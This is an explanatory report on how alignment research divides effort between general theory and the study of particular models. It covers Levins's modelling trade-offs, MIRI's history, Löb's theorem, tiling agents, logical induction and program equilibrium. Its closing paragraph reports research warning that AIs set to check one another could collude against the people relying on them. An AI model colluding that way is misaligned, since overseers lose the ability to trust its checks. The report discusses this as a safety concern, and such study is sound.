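# General theory or the study of particular systems: how alignment research should divide its effort

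## What is the choice between general theory and the study of particular systems?

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its designers or users intend. Some researchers look for general theory, meaning results that hold for a wide class of systems, such as all agents or all efficient algorithms. They draw mostly on logic, decision theory and cryptography. Others do model-specific analysis. They study one trained system, or a narrow family of them, and use facts about its design, training or internal workings to find out what it does and why. Researchers have argued since at least the mid-2010s over how much effort each kind of work deserves.

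In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes over others. People and chess programs are agents, but researchers disagree about whether a bacterium swimming towards sugar is one. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. A procedure called gradient descent sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly in whatever direction improves the network's score on its training task. This produces weights that let the network do the task, but no explanation of how it does it.

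The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, and researchers can experiment only on existing ones. A theorem about all agents would also cover future systems, if anyone could prove a useful one. An experiment on a single model can reveal far more detailed facts than such a theorem could, but nobody knows in advance which of those facts will hold for the next model.

### A ladder of assumptions

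Most results in the field have, or are meant to have, the form "every system in class C has property P". This report calls C the assumption class. The more a researcher assumes, the smaller C becomes, and the classes that matter for alignment can be roughly ordered from broad to narrow.

1. Any agent. The researcher assumes only that the system picks actions with some outcomes in view.
2. Expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises the sum over outcomes *o* of p(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*). If a delivered parcel is worth 10 to the agent and a lost one 0, it prefers a route with a 90% chance of delivery (expected utility 9) to one with an 80% chance (expected utility 8).
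3. Learners with limited computation. These systems improve with data, but they have finite time and memory and cannot work out every consequence of what they know.
4. Neural networks. The learner is now a set of weights that gradient descent has adjusted.
5. Transformers. This is the network design behind today's large language models, the systems that power chatbots. At each position in a text, a transformer computes how much to draw on each of the other positions available to it.
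6. One set of weights. The class has a single member, a particular trained model that researchers can copy, run and take apart.

If class C lies wholly inside class D, whatever is true of every member of D is also true of every member of C. Results therefore pass down the ladder for free, and they do not pass up. The same logic means that enlarging a class can never add to the list of properties its members share, and usually shortens it. A researcher can establish that one particular model answers a given question correctly. Transformers as a class do not share that property, and there may be very little of interest that all agents share. (Claims of impossibility run the other way. "No method works for every system in C" becomes easier to prove as C grows, and it may be false of a smaller class inside C.)

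The systems on one rung are not always a subset of those on the rung above. Exact maximisation of expected utility requires more computation than any physical machine has, so learners with limited computation are not a subset of the maximisers above them. Not every neural network is an agent, either; a network that labels photographs is hard to describe as pursuing anything. We can apply a theorem about maximisers to a real network only if we can also argue that the network behaves enough like a maximiser for the theorem to be relevant.

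The other caution is that general truths are not necessarily harder to prove, even though fewer truths hold for a broad class. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, whereas checking by hand whether one particular 300-digit number is prime would be hopeless. Generality sometimes helps by removing irrelevant detail, and a trained network with billions of weights contains a great deal of detail.

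### Robustness against tractability

An essay on the forum LessWrong arguing for "the science of deep learning" describes the choice as a trade-off between robustness and tractability. Alignment research aims to control future AI systems, which nobody can observe, so researchers have to make assumptions about them. Each added assumption makes the work more tractable, because it gives researchers more to prove and measure, but also less robust, because the conclusions may fail if the assumption is false. The author favors studying neural networks as a class, as a middle position between assuming that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023, which in the author's view assumes too much, and assuming only that they will be agents of some kind, which assumes too little.

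The essay criticised agent foundations, the research that tries to define agency, goals and reasoning precisely before anyone has chosen a particular AI design. Much of that research assumed little beyond expected-utility maximisation. The author granted that this work had helped to frame the alignment problem but judged that it had made little progress towards solving it.

The trade-off is less tidy than the names suggest. If one class of systems lies inside another, a future system is at least as likely to fall in the larger class, so the larger class is the safer bet. This rule doesn't hold when the classes only overlap. "Future AI will be a neural network" sounds far more specific than "future AI will maximise expected utility", but it may well be more likely to be true, as the essay's author pointed out. So moving to a more specific class can make a result more robust as well as more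 tractable. This is a serious problem for any general theory whose generality comes from an idealisation that real systems do not satisfy.

Robustness also depends on how far ahead one looks. A reader of the essay objected that human values would have to survive a second transition, from the first very capable neural networks to whatever those networks build. Their successors might be hand-written search programs or networks with a quite different training rule. Someone concerned mainly with the next ten years of AI can safely assume more than someone who wants a guarantee to hold through that transition.

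### The same problem in population biology

The ecologist Richard Levins described a similar trade-off decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) estimated that a faithful model of several species that evolve, age and compete in a changing environment would need perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations. Some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, the computers of the day could not solve the equations, and even a solution would be an expression with no meaning for a human reader. Biologists must therefore simplify, and Levins thought they could not maximise generality, realism and precision all at once.

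Levins saw different groups of colleagues give up generality, realism or precision. Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured what mattered for one organism over a short period and made exact, testable predictions about it. Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey that left out time lags and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth, and hoped the errors would cancel, as physicists do when they ignore friction. Levins and Robert MacArthur gave up precision and settled for qualitative predictions, such as how tropical species should differ from temperate ones.

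Model-specific analysis in alignment is the fishery biologist's strategy. The pair "robustness and tractability" leaves out the third term, realism, which separates two ways a general theory of agents can fall short. The theory may be exact about agents that could never exist. Or it may be true of real systems but too vague to build anything with, like the claim that most goals give an agent some reason to acquire resources. Relaxing the idealisation would help the first kind of theory, while the second needs more detail about the systems it covers.

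Trained neural networks also differ from ecosystems in a way that favours the study of particular models. Two of Levins's three obstacles to the brute-force approach disappear for a trained network, because its developers have the exact value of every parameter and can run the whole system as often as they like. No ecologist has ever had so complete a record of a forest. Levins's other obstacle remains, which is that the complete description means nothing to a human reader. For future networks, all three obstacles still apply, because nobody has such a record of them yet.

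Levins proposed deriving the same result from several models that simplify in different ways, to guard against conclusions that depend on a convenient simplification. He called a result on which the models agree a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". (The essay uses "robust" differently, to describe an assumption that will hold in future.) For example, Levins argued that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He reached this result by a geometric argument, an optimisation argument, and a simple one-gene model of inheritance.

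His counter-example is the claim that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations. It follows from the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K the number the environment can support, which may vary. But the result is an artefact of the formula, in which a high r also speeds up the crash whenever the population exceeds K. Adding a term −px for losses to outside predators can reverse the conclusion. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. At p = 0.1, doubling r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises it from half of K to three quarters. Researchers could test theorems about idealised agents in the same way, by changing a simplification that nobody believes anyway and checking whether the conclusion still holds, which takes little work.

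The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober later challenged the trade-off, in part with cases where one change to a model improves its generality, realism and precision together. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied such cases. A poor model can become more general and more realistic at once. A gain in one has to reduce the other only when the model is already at the limit of what is possible. Matthewson, in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, likewise treats trade-offs as relationships of attenuation, which limit how far a model can have several virtues together. Nobody has shown that alignment research is near its limit. Short of that limit, a piece of work may gain in both breadth and detail, and such work is not evidence against the trade-off.

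In his reply, Levins also warns people who study particular systems that extra detail can make a model less realistic. "Plants need nutrients" is general and true, but a model that names only zinc and magnesium is misleading, because at that level of detail, omitting nitrogen implies that it does not matter. An account of a neural network that describes a few parts closely and omits the rest could mislead in the same way.

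### Generality and method

How wide a class of systems a result covers is separate from how researchers establish it. Researchers have used both proofs and experiments to establish general results, and both to establish results about particular models, though people often speak as if general theory meant proofs and model-specific work meant experiments.

| | Broad class | One system or a narrow family |
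|---|---|---|
| Proof | No algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether that program will ever stop | For one trained network and one image, no change to the pixels below a set size alters the label the network gives |
| Experiment | Researchers train many networks of different sizes and measure how error falls as size grows | Researchers switch off parts of one language model to see which parts it needs for one task |

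Keeping these apart clears up part of the disagreement. The complaint that theory has no contact with real systems is about idealised assumption classes, so it doesn't apply to the proof about a single image-labelling network. The complaint that experimental findings will not carry over to later models is strongest against experiments on one model, and weaker against a regularity found in hundreds of networks with different designs.

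Proof and experiment, however, tend to yield different kinds of generality. A mathematical generalisation covers every member of its class. As Levins observed, a scientific one can be valuable even if it holds only for "most" tropical forests or the majority of beetles, whereas a mathematician has little use for a theorem that is only often true. A statement about every neural network applies to the next transformer, but a statement about most neural networks may fail for transformers as a group, just as a statement about most beetles may fail for a whole family of beetles. This is a weakness in a safety guarantee, because the exceptions may be the systems one cares about.

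### How the two approaches came apart

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, started the programme that made general theory prominent in alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was quite wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

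In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that good performance in tests could never justify enough confidence that a smarter-than-human system was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues beneficial goals. For example, an evolutionary search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A superhuman system would find even stranger solutions, and the stakes would be higher.

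They wanted instead a formal understanding of precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and precisely why it can be expected to solve it. The second part had to wait for actual designs, but they thought work on the first could begin at once. They compared that work to computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but it would be hard to justify trusting any practical shortcut without first having the idea of the tree.

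The analogy with chess supports less than its proponents wanted. Chess has short, explicit rules and an agreed definition of winning, so Shannon had a clear problem to describe. For alignment, finding the equivalent of the rules is most of the task. Shannon's example shows how valuable a formal statement of the alignment problem would be, but not whether one exists.

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems on which progress was already possible, that few others were studying, that were specific to alignment rather than AI in general, and that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. They also wanted problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. They deliberately chose the most general problems, which made sense because they could not guess what a smarter-than-human system would look like. The next section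 covers the theorems that followed, many of them about agents that reason about themselves.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in November 2016 that such a guess was possible. He suggested that developers might build "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that can match human behaviour using known methods and no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. These methods include neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Christiano put the chance of this above 10% and thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that powerful AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and that alignment work would also matter more in that case, perhaps ten times more if AI came within 15 years than if it came later. Even if the guess was wrong, he thought the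 AI that people did build would probably share many techniques with prosaic AGI.

Christiano answered the objection that too many details were still unknown by considering the worst case, in which each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely design has probability p, a researcher who works on it has probability p of doing useful work, so learning the right design in advance could speed up the research by a factor of at most 1/p. At p = 20%, the gain is at most fivefold. The argument is weaker when p is small, and p shrinks quickly if many small details matter. Christiano expected large architectural choices to matter most, and there are few of those.

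Some at MIRI believed that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that "this problem cannot be solved" is a claim about every possible solution, and that nobody had argued for it with nearly enough rigour.

Christiano was looking for an approach that would work however the unknown details turned out. He proposed narrowing the scope somewhat, to systems trained by known methods, while still looking for something that held for all of them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat this as a dispute between general theory and the study of particular models.

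Christiano's forecast was right. Ngo (2026) concedes in *What just happened?*, a highly critical history of the field, that AGI is now much closer and that no fundamentally new understanding of intelligence has emerged along the way. But Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes the forecast from the research strategy that came with it, since someone can correctly predict how people will build powerful AI and still be wrong about how to make it safe. Ngo argues that the field stopped looking for deep, generalisable science and instead made repeated improvements to existing systems. The second part of *What just happened?* blames the resulting "pragmatic alignment" for helping the leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety.

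A reader of the history answered that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would have to rest on absurd simplifications. Ngo responded that people could have said the same of motion before Newton and of life before Darwin, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody yet understands. That is fair, but some subjects do stay messy, and a list of famous successes leaves them out.

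MIRI moved away from theory in stages. In 2017 it put its main effort into a more engineering-heavy line of alignment research, while a small team continued to work on agent foundations. In December 2020 Nate Soares reported that the engineering-heavy push had largely failed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* named public communication and policy change as the organisation's new top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. Demski (2024), a member of the team, said more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that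 MIRI had eliminated it.

MIRI was the best-known sponsor of general theory. Its stated reason for giving up the approach was that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that the work would yield significant results in the time available, given how fast AI was advancing. Critics of general theory sometimes cite the decision as a verdict on the approach, but the stated reason is narrower than that. Soares and Yudkowsky had also lost confidence in the rest of technical alignment research, so their decision doesn't show that model-specific analysis is a better bet. The trial was also small. Scott Garrabrant, a member of the team, once estimated that an average of about four publicly visible researchers had worked on agent foundations at MIRI over the preceding decade.

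## What has logic established about agents that reason about themselves?

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that almost any advanced AI would face. One arises when an AI can rewrite its own program or build a replacement. Before it does so, it needs some reason to believe that the new version will pursue the same goals. If the new version is to be cleverer, the old one cannot predict everything its successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning, which may be of the same kind as its own. Logicians have known since the 1930s that this sort of self-endorsement causes problems.

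### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so a system T that contains arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for "T has a proof of P".

Anyone who relies on T believes, for every statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true (□P → P). But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove □P → P only when it already proves P. T can also prove a version of this theorem about itself, □(□P → P) → □P.

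The proof uses a self-referring sentence. For any P, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P, or "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof. Then □S → P has one too, because it is equivalent to S. □S also has a proof, because the proof of S can be verified in T, and combining these gives a proof of P. This whole argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □S → □P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S, so T proves S. T therefore proves □S as well, and P follows from □S and □S → P.

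Let P be a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proves this, T also proves that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that would approve the construction of other agents with very similar designs and goals. They called this "tiling" because the approval repeats from one generation to the next like a pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for the most straightforward design.

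Suppose an agent A acts only once it has proved in T that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build B, which will follow the same rule with the same T but will have more time and better information. A cannot predict B's actions. A can derive from B's source code only that, for any action b, if B does b then □(b is safe), meaning that T proves b is safe. A needs to know that if B does b then b is safe, so it also needs □(b is safe) → b is safe for every action b that B might choose.

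By Löb's theorem, if T proved that step for some action, T would prove that the action was safe. If T proved the step for every action, T would prove that every action was safe, including draining the coolant from a reactor, and A would have no grounds for refusing anything. So a trustworthy T doesn't prove the step for every action, and A must refuse to build B, even though B follows A's own rule.

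An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. The fifth successor uses T₀, the weakest system in the sequence, so it can't approve another successor this way. An AI built like this would lose some reasoning power each time it improved itself.

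Some critics consider the problem artificial because engineers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no algorithm can do this for all programs, and the difficult cases rarely come up. This is a good reply to the claim that Löb's theorem makes safe self-modification impossible. But engineers check programs whose required behaviour they can write down. The agent in the tiling problem wants to build a successor that will find proofs the agent could not find, so it has to approve decisions it has never seen. The limits of real hardware don't remove this difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for provers with bounded time and memory.

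### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. In May 2025, *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) discussed a much simpler way around it, using a toy problem in which a program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether, given another program's source code, it accepts that program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate, which stands in for being safe, and accept a broad range of successors, but no chain of successors should lead to a program that refuses chocolate.

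A program X is *good* if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors starting with X takes the chocolate. The natural design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. Bot therefore accepts a copy of itself only if T proves that Bot is good. This requires T to prove, for every Y, that □(Y is good) → Y is good. If Y refuses the chocolate, "Y is good" is false, and the formula becomes the claim that T is consistent. T cannot prove its own consistency, so Bot rejects its copy.

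Payor fixes this by changing the definition. X is *good\** if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts some Y, T *has a proof* that Y is good\*. Logic permits this definition to refer to itself because it does so only inside a □. The new program, Bot\*, accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good\*. The claim that Bot\* is good\* then reduces to □(Y is good\*) → □(Y is good\*) for every Y. T proves this immediately because it has the form "if Q, then Q", so Bot\* accepts its own copy. It also accepts Bot and every program that Bot would accept.

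The drawback of this remedy is that Bot\* proves only that each of its descendants will have a proof about the next, not that all of them will take the chocolate. To conclude that they will, whoever decides to run the program has to believe that what T proves is true, and this belief is not part of T. This drawback seems acceptable for people who already trust Peano arithmetic.

It is also fragile, as Payor acknowledged, adding that someone else had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. For example, Bot\* rejects a program that accepts Y once it has proved that a *proof exists* that Y is good\*, even though anyone who trusts T would consider this harmless. To accept the program, Bot\* would need T to prove □□(Y is good\*) → □(Y is good\*), and Löb's theorem again blocks this.

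A contributor to the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, preferred to prove safety properties of the system as a whole and show that they carry over to successors under reasonable assumptions. The contributor thought it a mistake to seek a proof of safety for every action.

Another option is to give up certainty. A reader of Payor's post suggested that each program need only show that its successor will very probably behave. If the first successor has at most a 0.5% chance of going wrong, and the limit halves with each generation, the total risk over an endless chain stays below 1%. Payor worried about where the probabilities would come from and why anyone should trust them.

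Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not stop agents that reason with probabilities from tiling. Armstrong did not show that such agents do tile. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, under assumptions that real agents may not meet. One assumption is that the agent knows which option its future self will rate best. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this and shows that an error in that knowledge carries through to the final result without growing. But tiling is guaranteed only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

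An agent also has no well-defined expectation of what would follow from an action it never takes, because the calculation divides by the action's probability, which is zero. Designers often deal with this by making the agent occasionally try every action at random. But the tiling argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* fails for agents that explore at random, because it requires the agent to always take the action it rates highest.

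### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Payor's question about where the probabilities come from is hard because ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logic. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", since a true statement follows from anything. By the laws of probability, if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

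In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that lack the time to work everything out. The paper models the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents represents 70% confidence. The prices change from day to day while a slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proved statements.

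Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is an efficient procedure that produces a set of orders on each day *n*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its holdings on a given day have a value under each assignment of true and false to the statements that does not conflict, by simple and-or-not logic, with what the prover has listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

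Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the statement on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then. Its shares are now worth $1 each, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can profit without determining which statements are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two statements is true but will never determine which. If a share pays $1 when its statement is true, ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 together. A trader that can repeat this purchase indefinitely exploits the market. Each trader can therefore correct one kind of inconsistency in the prices without any other knowledge.

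Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such a market. The program lists all efficient traders, gives each a set of limited budgets, and combines them into one giant trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The giant trader therefore gains at most $1 in total, so it can't exploit the market. If any single efficient trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

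Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. This requirement also handles self-referential statements, such as "the price of this statement on day *n* is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, no price would be stable. But a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. On a long sequence of such statements, the market's prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether a given price will be below it.

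### A distant digit of π

Let the *n*th statement be "the digit of π at position A(*n*) is a 7", where A grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day *n*. What should this statement's price be on day *n*?

Suppose that sevens make up a tenth of these digits, and that no efficient trader can pick out a subset of them in which sevens are more or less common. Now suppose the market keeps returning to a price of 8 cents. A trader can buy a share at that price, wait for the prover to settle the digit, and then buy another. A thousand shares cost $80, and about a hundred of them pay $1 each, for a profit of about $20. The trader never has more than one unsettled share, and the proportion of sevens approaches a tenth, so its losses are limited while its profits grow without limit. It therefore exploits the market. If the price kept returning to 12 cents, a trader could profit in the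 same way by selling. In a logical inductor, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* must therefore approach 10 cents as *n* grows.

Each new statement costs 10 cents while its digit is still too hard to calculate, which matches the 10% chance a sensible person would give it. Once the prover settles the digit, the price of that statement moves towards $0 or $1.

### What a logical inductor guarantees

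The criterion mentions only traders and profits, but Garrabrant and colleagues derived a long list of properties from it. These matter most here.

- The price of every statement settles down to a limit. The limits obey the laws of probability, with $1 for everything the prover's axioms imply and $0 for everything they refute.
- If an efficient procedure generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. The market learns to trust the procedure, much as the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust the unproved formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him.
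- For any computable function *f*, a market based on Peano arithmetic becomes confident that no contradiction has a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", with no limit on length, stays strictly between $0 and $1 for ever.
- The market trusts its own future prices. Roughly, its probability for a statement, given that it will later put that probability above 95%, is at least about 95%.

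The last property is the one needed for the tiling problem. Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from proving "if I come to prove it, it is true" for every statement. A logical inductor can still believe something close to "if I come to think it likely, it is likely", with the right exceptions for paradoxical statements, because its trust in its future beliefs is approximate.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that they and earlier writers wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm only to be computable and to prevent any efficient trader from exploiting it. Ten more of the properties followed from these two, which is good evidence that the definition captures something real about reasoning under limited time.

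### What it does not guarantee

None of these guarantees comes with a useful deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no general computable rule can tell us how long to wait for the price of any provable statement to come within a given margin of $1, such as one cent. With such a rule, a computer could decide whether any given statement had a proof. It would search for a proof while watching for a day on which the price was lower than the rule allowed for a provable statement. One of the two would eventually turn up, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. But no program can decide which statements are provable in a system as expressive as Peano arithmetic.

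Logical inductors also stay logical inductors if someone changes their prices on any finite number of days. A market could have nonsensical prices for its first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion, so no finite record of a system's beliefs can show whether it satisfies the criterion. Payor raised a related worry about basing a chain of trust on logical induction, because the theory guarantees only that errors introduced by an adversary eventually stop. This is a serious weakness for alignment, since a machine that makes finitely many mistakes can make all of them during its working life.

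The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it cannot concentrate its computation on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). One of the 17 properties on the list is impossible for any algorithm of this kind. No computable method can have beliefs that become fully consistent in the limit and also become certain of every true "for all numbers" statement as it checks more and more cases.

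### Agents inside the world they model

In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, grouped these problems under the name *embedded agency*. Textbook models usually put the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons and sees pictures, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. AIXI, an idealised agent that a later section examines, is of this type. A real AI is a physical part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. People, other programs and the AI itself can read and change its code. Logical induction is relevant to the limits of the agent's model, and tiling is relevant to its ability to change itself.

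Embedding also makes it hard to say what a choice is. Suppose an agent that knows its own source code can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so would yield more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P itself, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

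Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid, but it mistakenly uses the "if" of formal logic to answer "what would happen if I did this?" Researchers have not agreed on what should replace it. Logical induction helps somewhat, because it must assign sensible probabilities for a while to statements that will later be disproved. But Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that its answers about impossible situations would be reasonable.

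An agent may also have to predict other agents that are as capable as itself and are predicting it in turn. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano addressed this in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, a device similar to continuous trading. But reflective oracles are in general uncomputable, so they describe what consistent mutual prediction would look like without providing a way to build it.

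### How much of this helps alignment?

The existence of logical inductors shows that a reasoner can trust itself despite Gödel's and Löb's theorems. It was reasonable to fear otherwise, but the theorems are an obstacle only for agents that demand proof. Logical inductors are also an explicit example of a computable reasoner with accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which was not clearly possible before.

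On other matters, logic has made the question more precise. Researchers can now say exactly what it would take for an agent to approve its successors, and show which designs fail and at what step. They still have no design that works in a rich environment under assumptions a real machine could meet. All the tiling results also take the standard of safety as given. The standard in Payor's example is a liking for chocolate. An agent that faithfully passed on a badly chosen goal would satisfy the same theorems, so this work on preserving goals leaves open how to specify a good one.

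Today's language models are not built on any of this work. They are trained by gradient descent, they do not assign probabilities to statements by simulating traders, and their developers do not ask them for a proof before training the next model. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that "Logical inductors are not intended for practical use". They compared their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run. Yet its basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would lead to practical methods too.

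The follow-up work on tiling is still theoretical. Payor has spent most of 2025 and 2026 on better foundations for theorem proving and formally verified software. Researchers in that field do apply logic to working programs, but only when someone can write down what the program should do.

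## What has decision theory established about goals, power and shutdown?

Löb's theorem keeps an agent from trusting every proof it might later find. It also lets two programs cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts that neither will. Decision theorists have used it and simpler tools to study whether capable agents would cooperate with each other, seek power, let people switch them off, and need to understand their surroundings.

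### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two players who each maximise their own payoff get 1 each instead of 3.

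In another version of the game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One example is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this equilibrium is very fragile, because an irrelevant comment in one copy's code makes the other defect.

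Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. To see why, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ mean "it is provable in Peano arithmetic that". From the programs' code, Peano arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately, and both programs cooperate. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem it then also proves "A and B", so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

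FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, because the proof depends on what the programs do, not how their code is written. No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as what Peano arithmetic proves is true. However, FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

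These programs can search for a proof of any length. Versions limited to proofs up to a fixed length also cooperate with their copies if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalised the theory of these limited programs in the proof checker Lean and settled an open question about the outcome when two of them play each other.

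The main objection is that the theory shows that cooperation is possible, but not that capable agents would choose it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and Barasz and colleagues met several obstacles in trying to find a useful sense in which one program is best. The theory also assumes that each player sees all of the other's code and can prove things about it, and nobody knows how to do this for a language model with billions of weights.

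Duclaux and colleagues relaxed the assumption of full access, giving each program only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They take this as a warning about safety schemes that use one AI to check another, where "mutual cooperation" means that the two AIs collude against the people relying on them.

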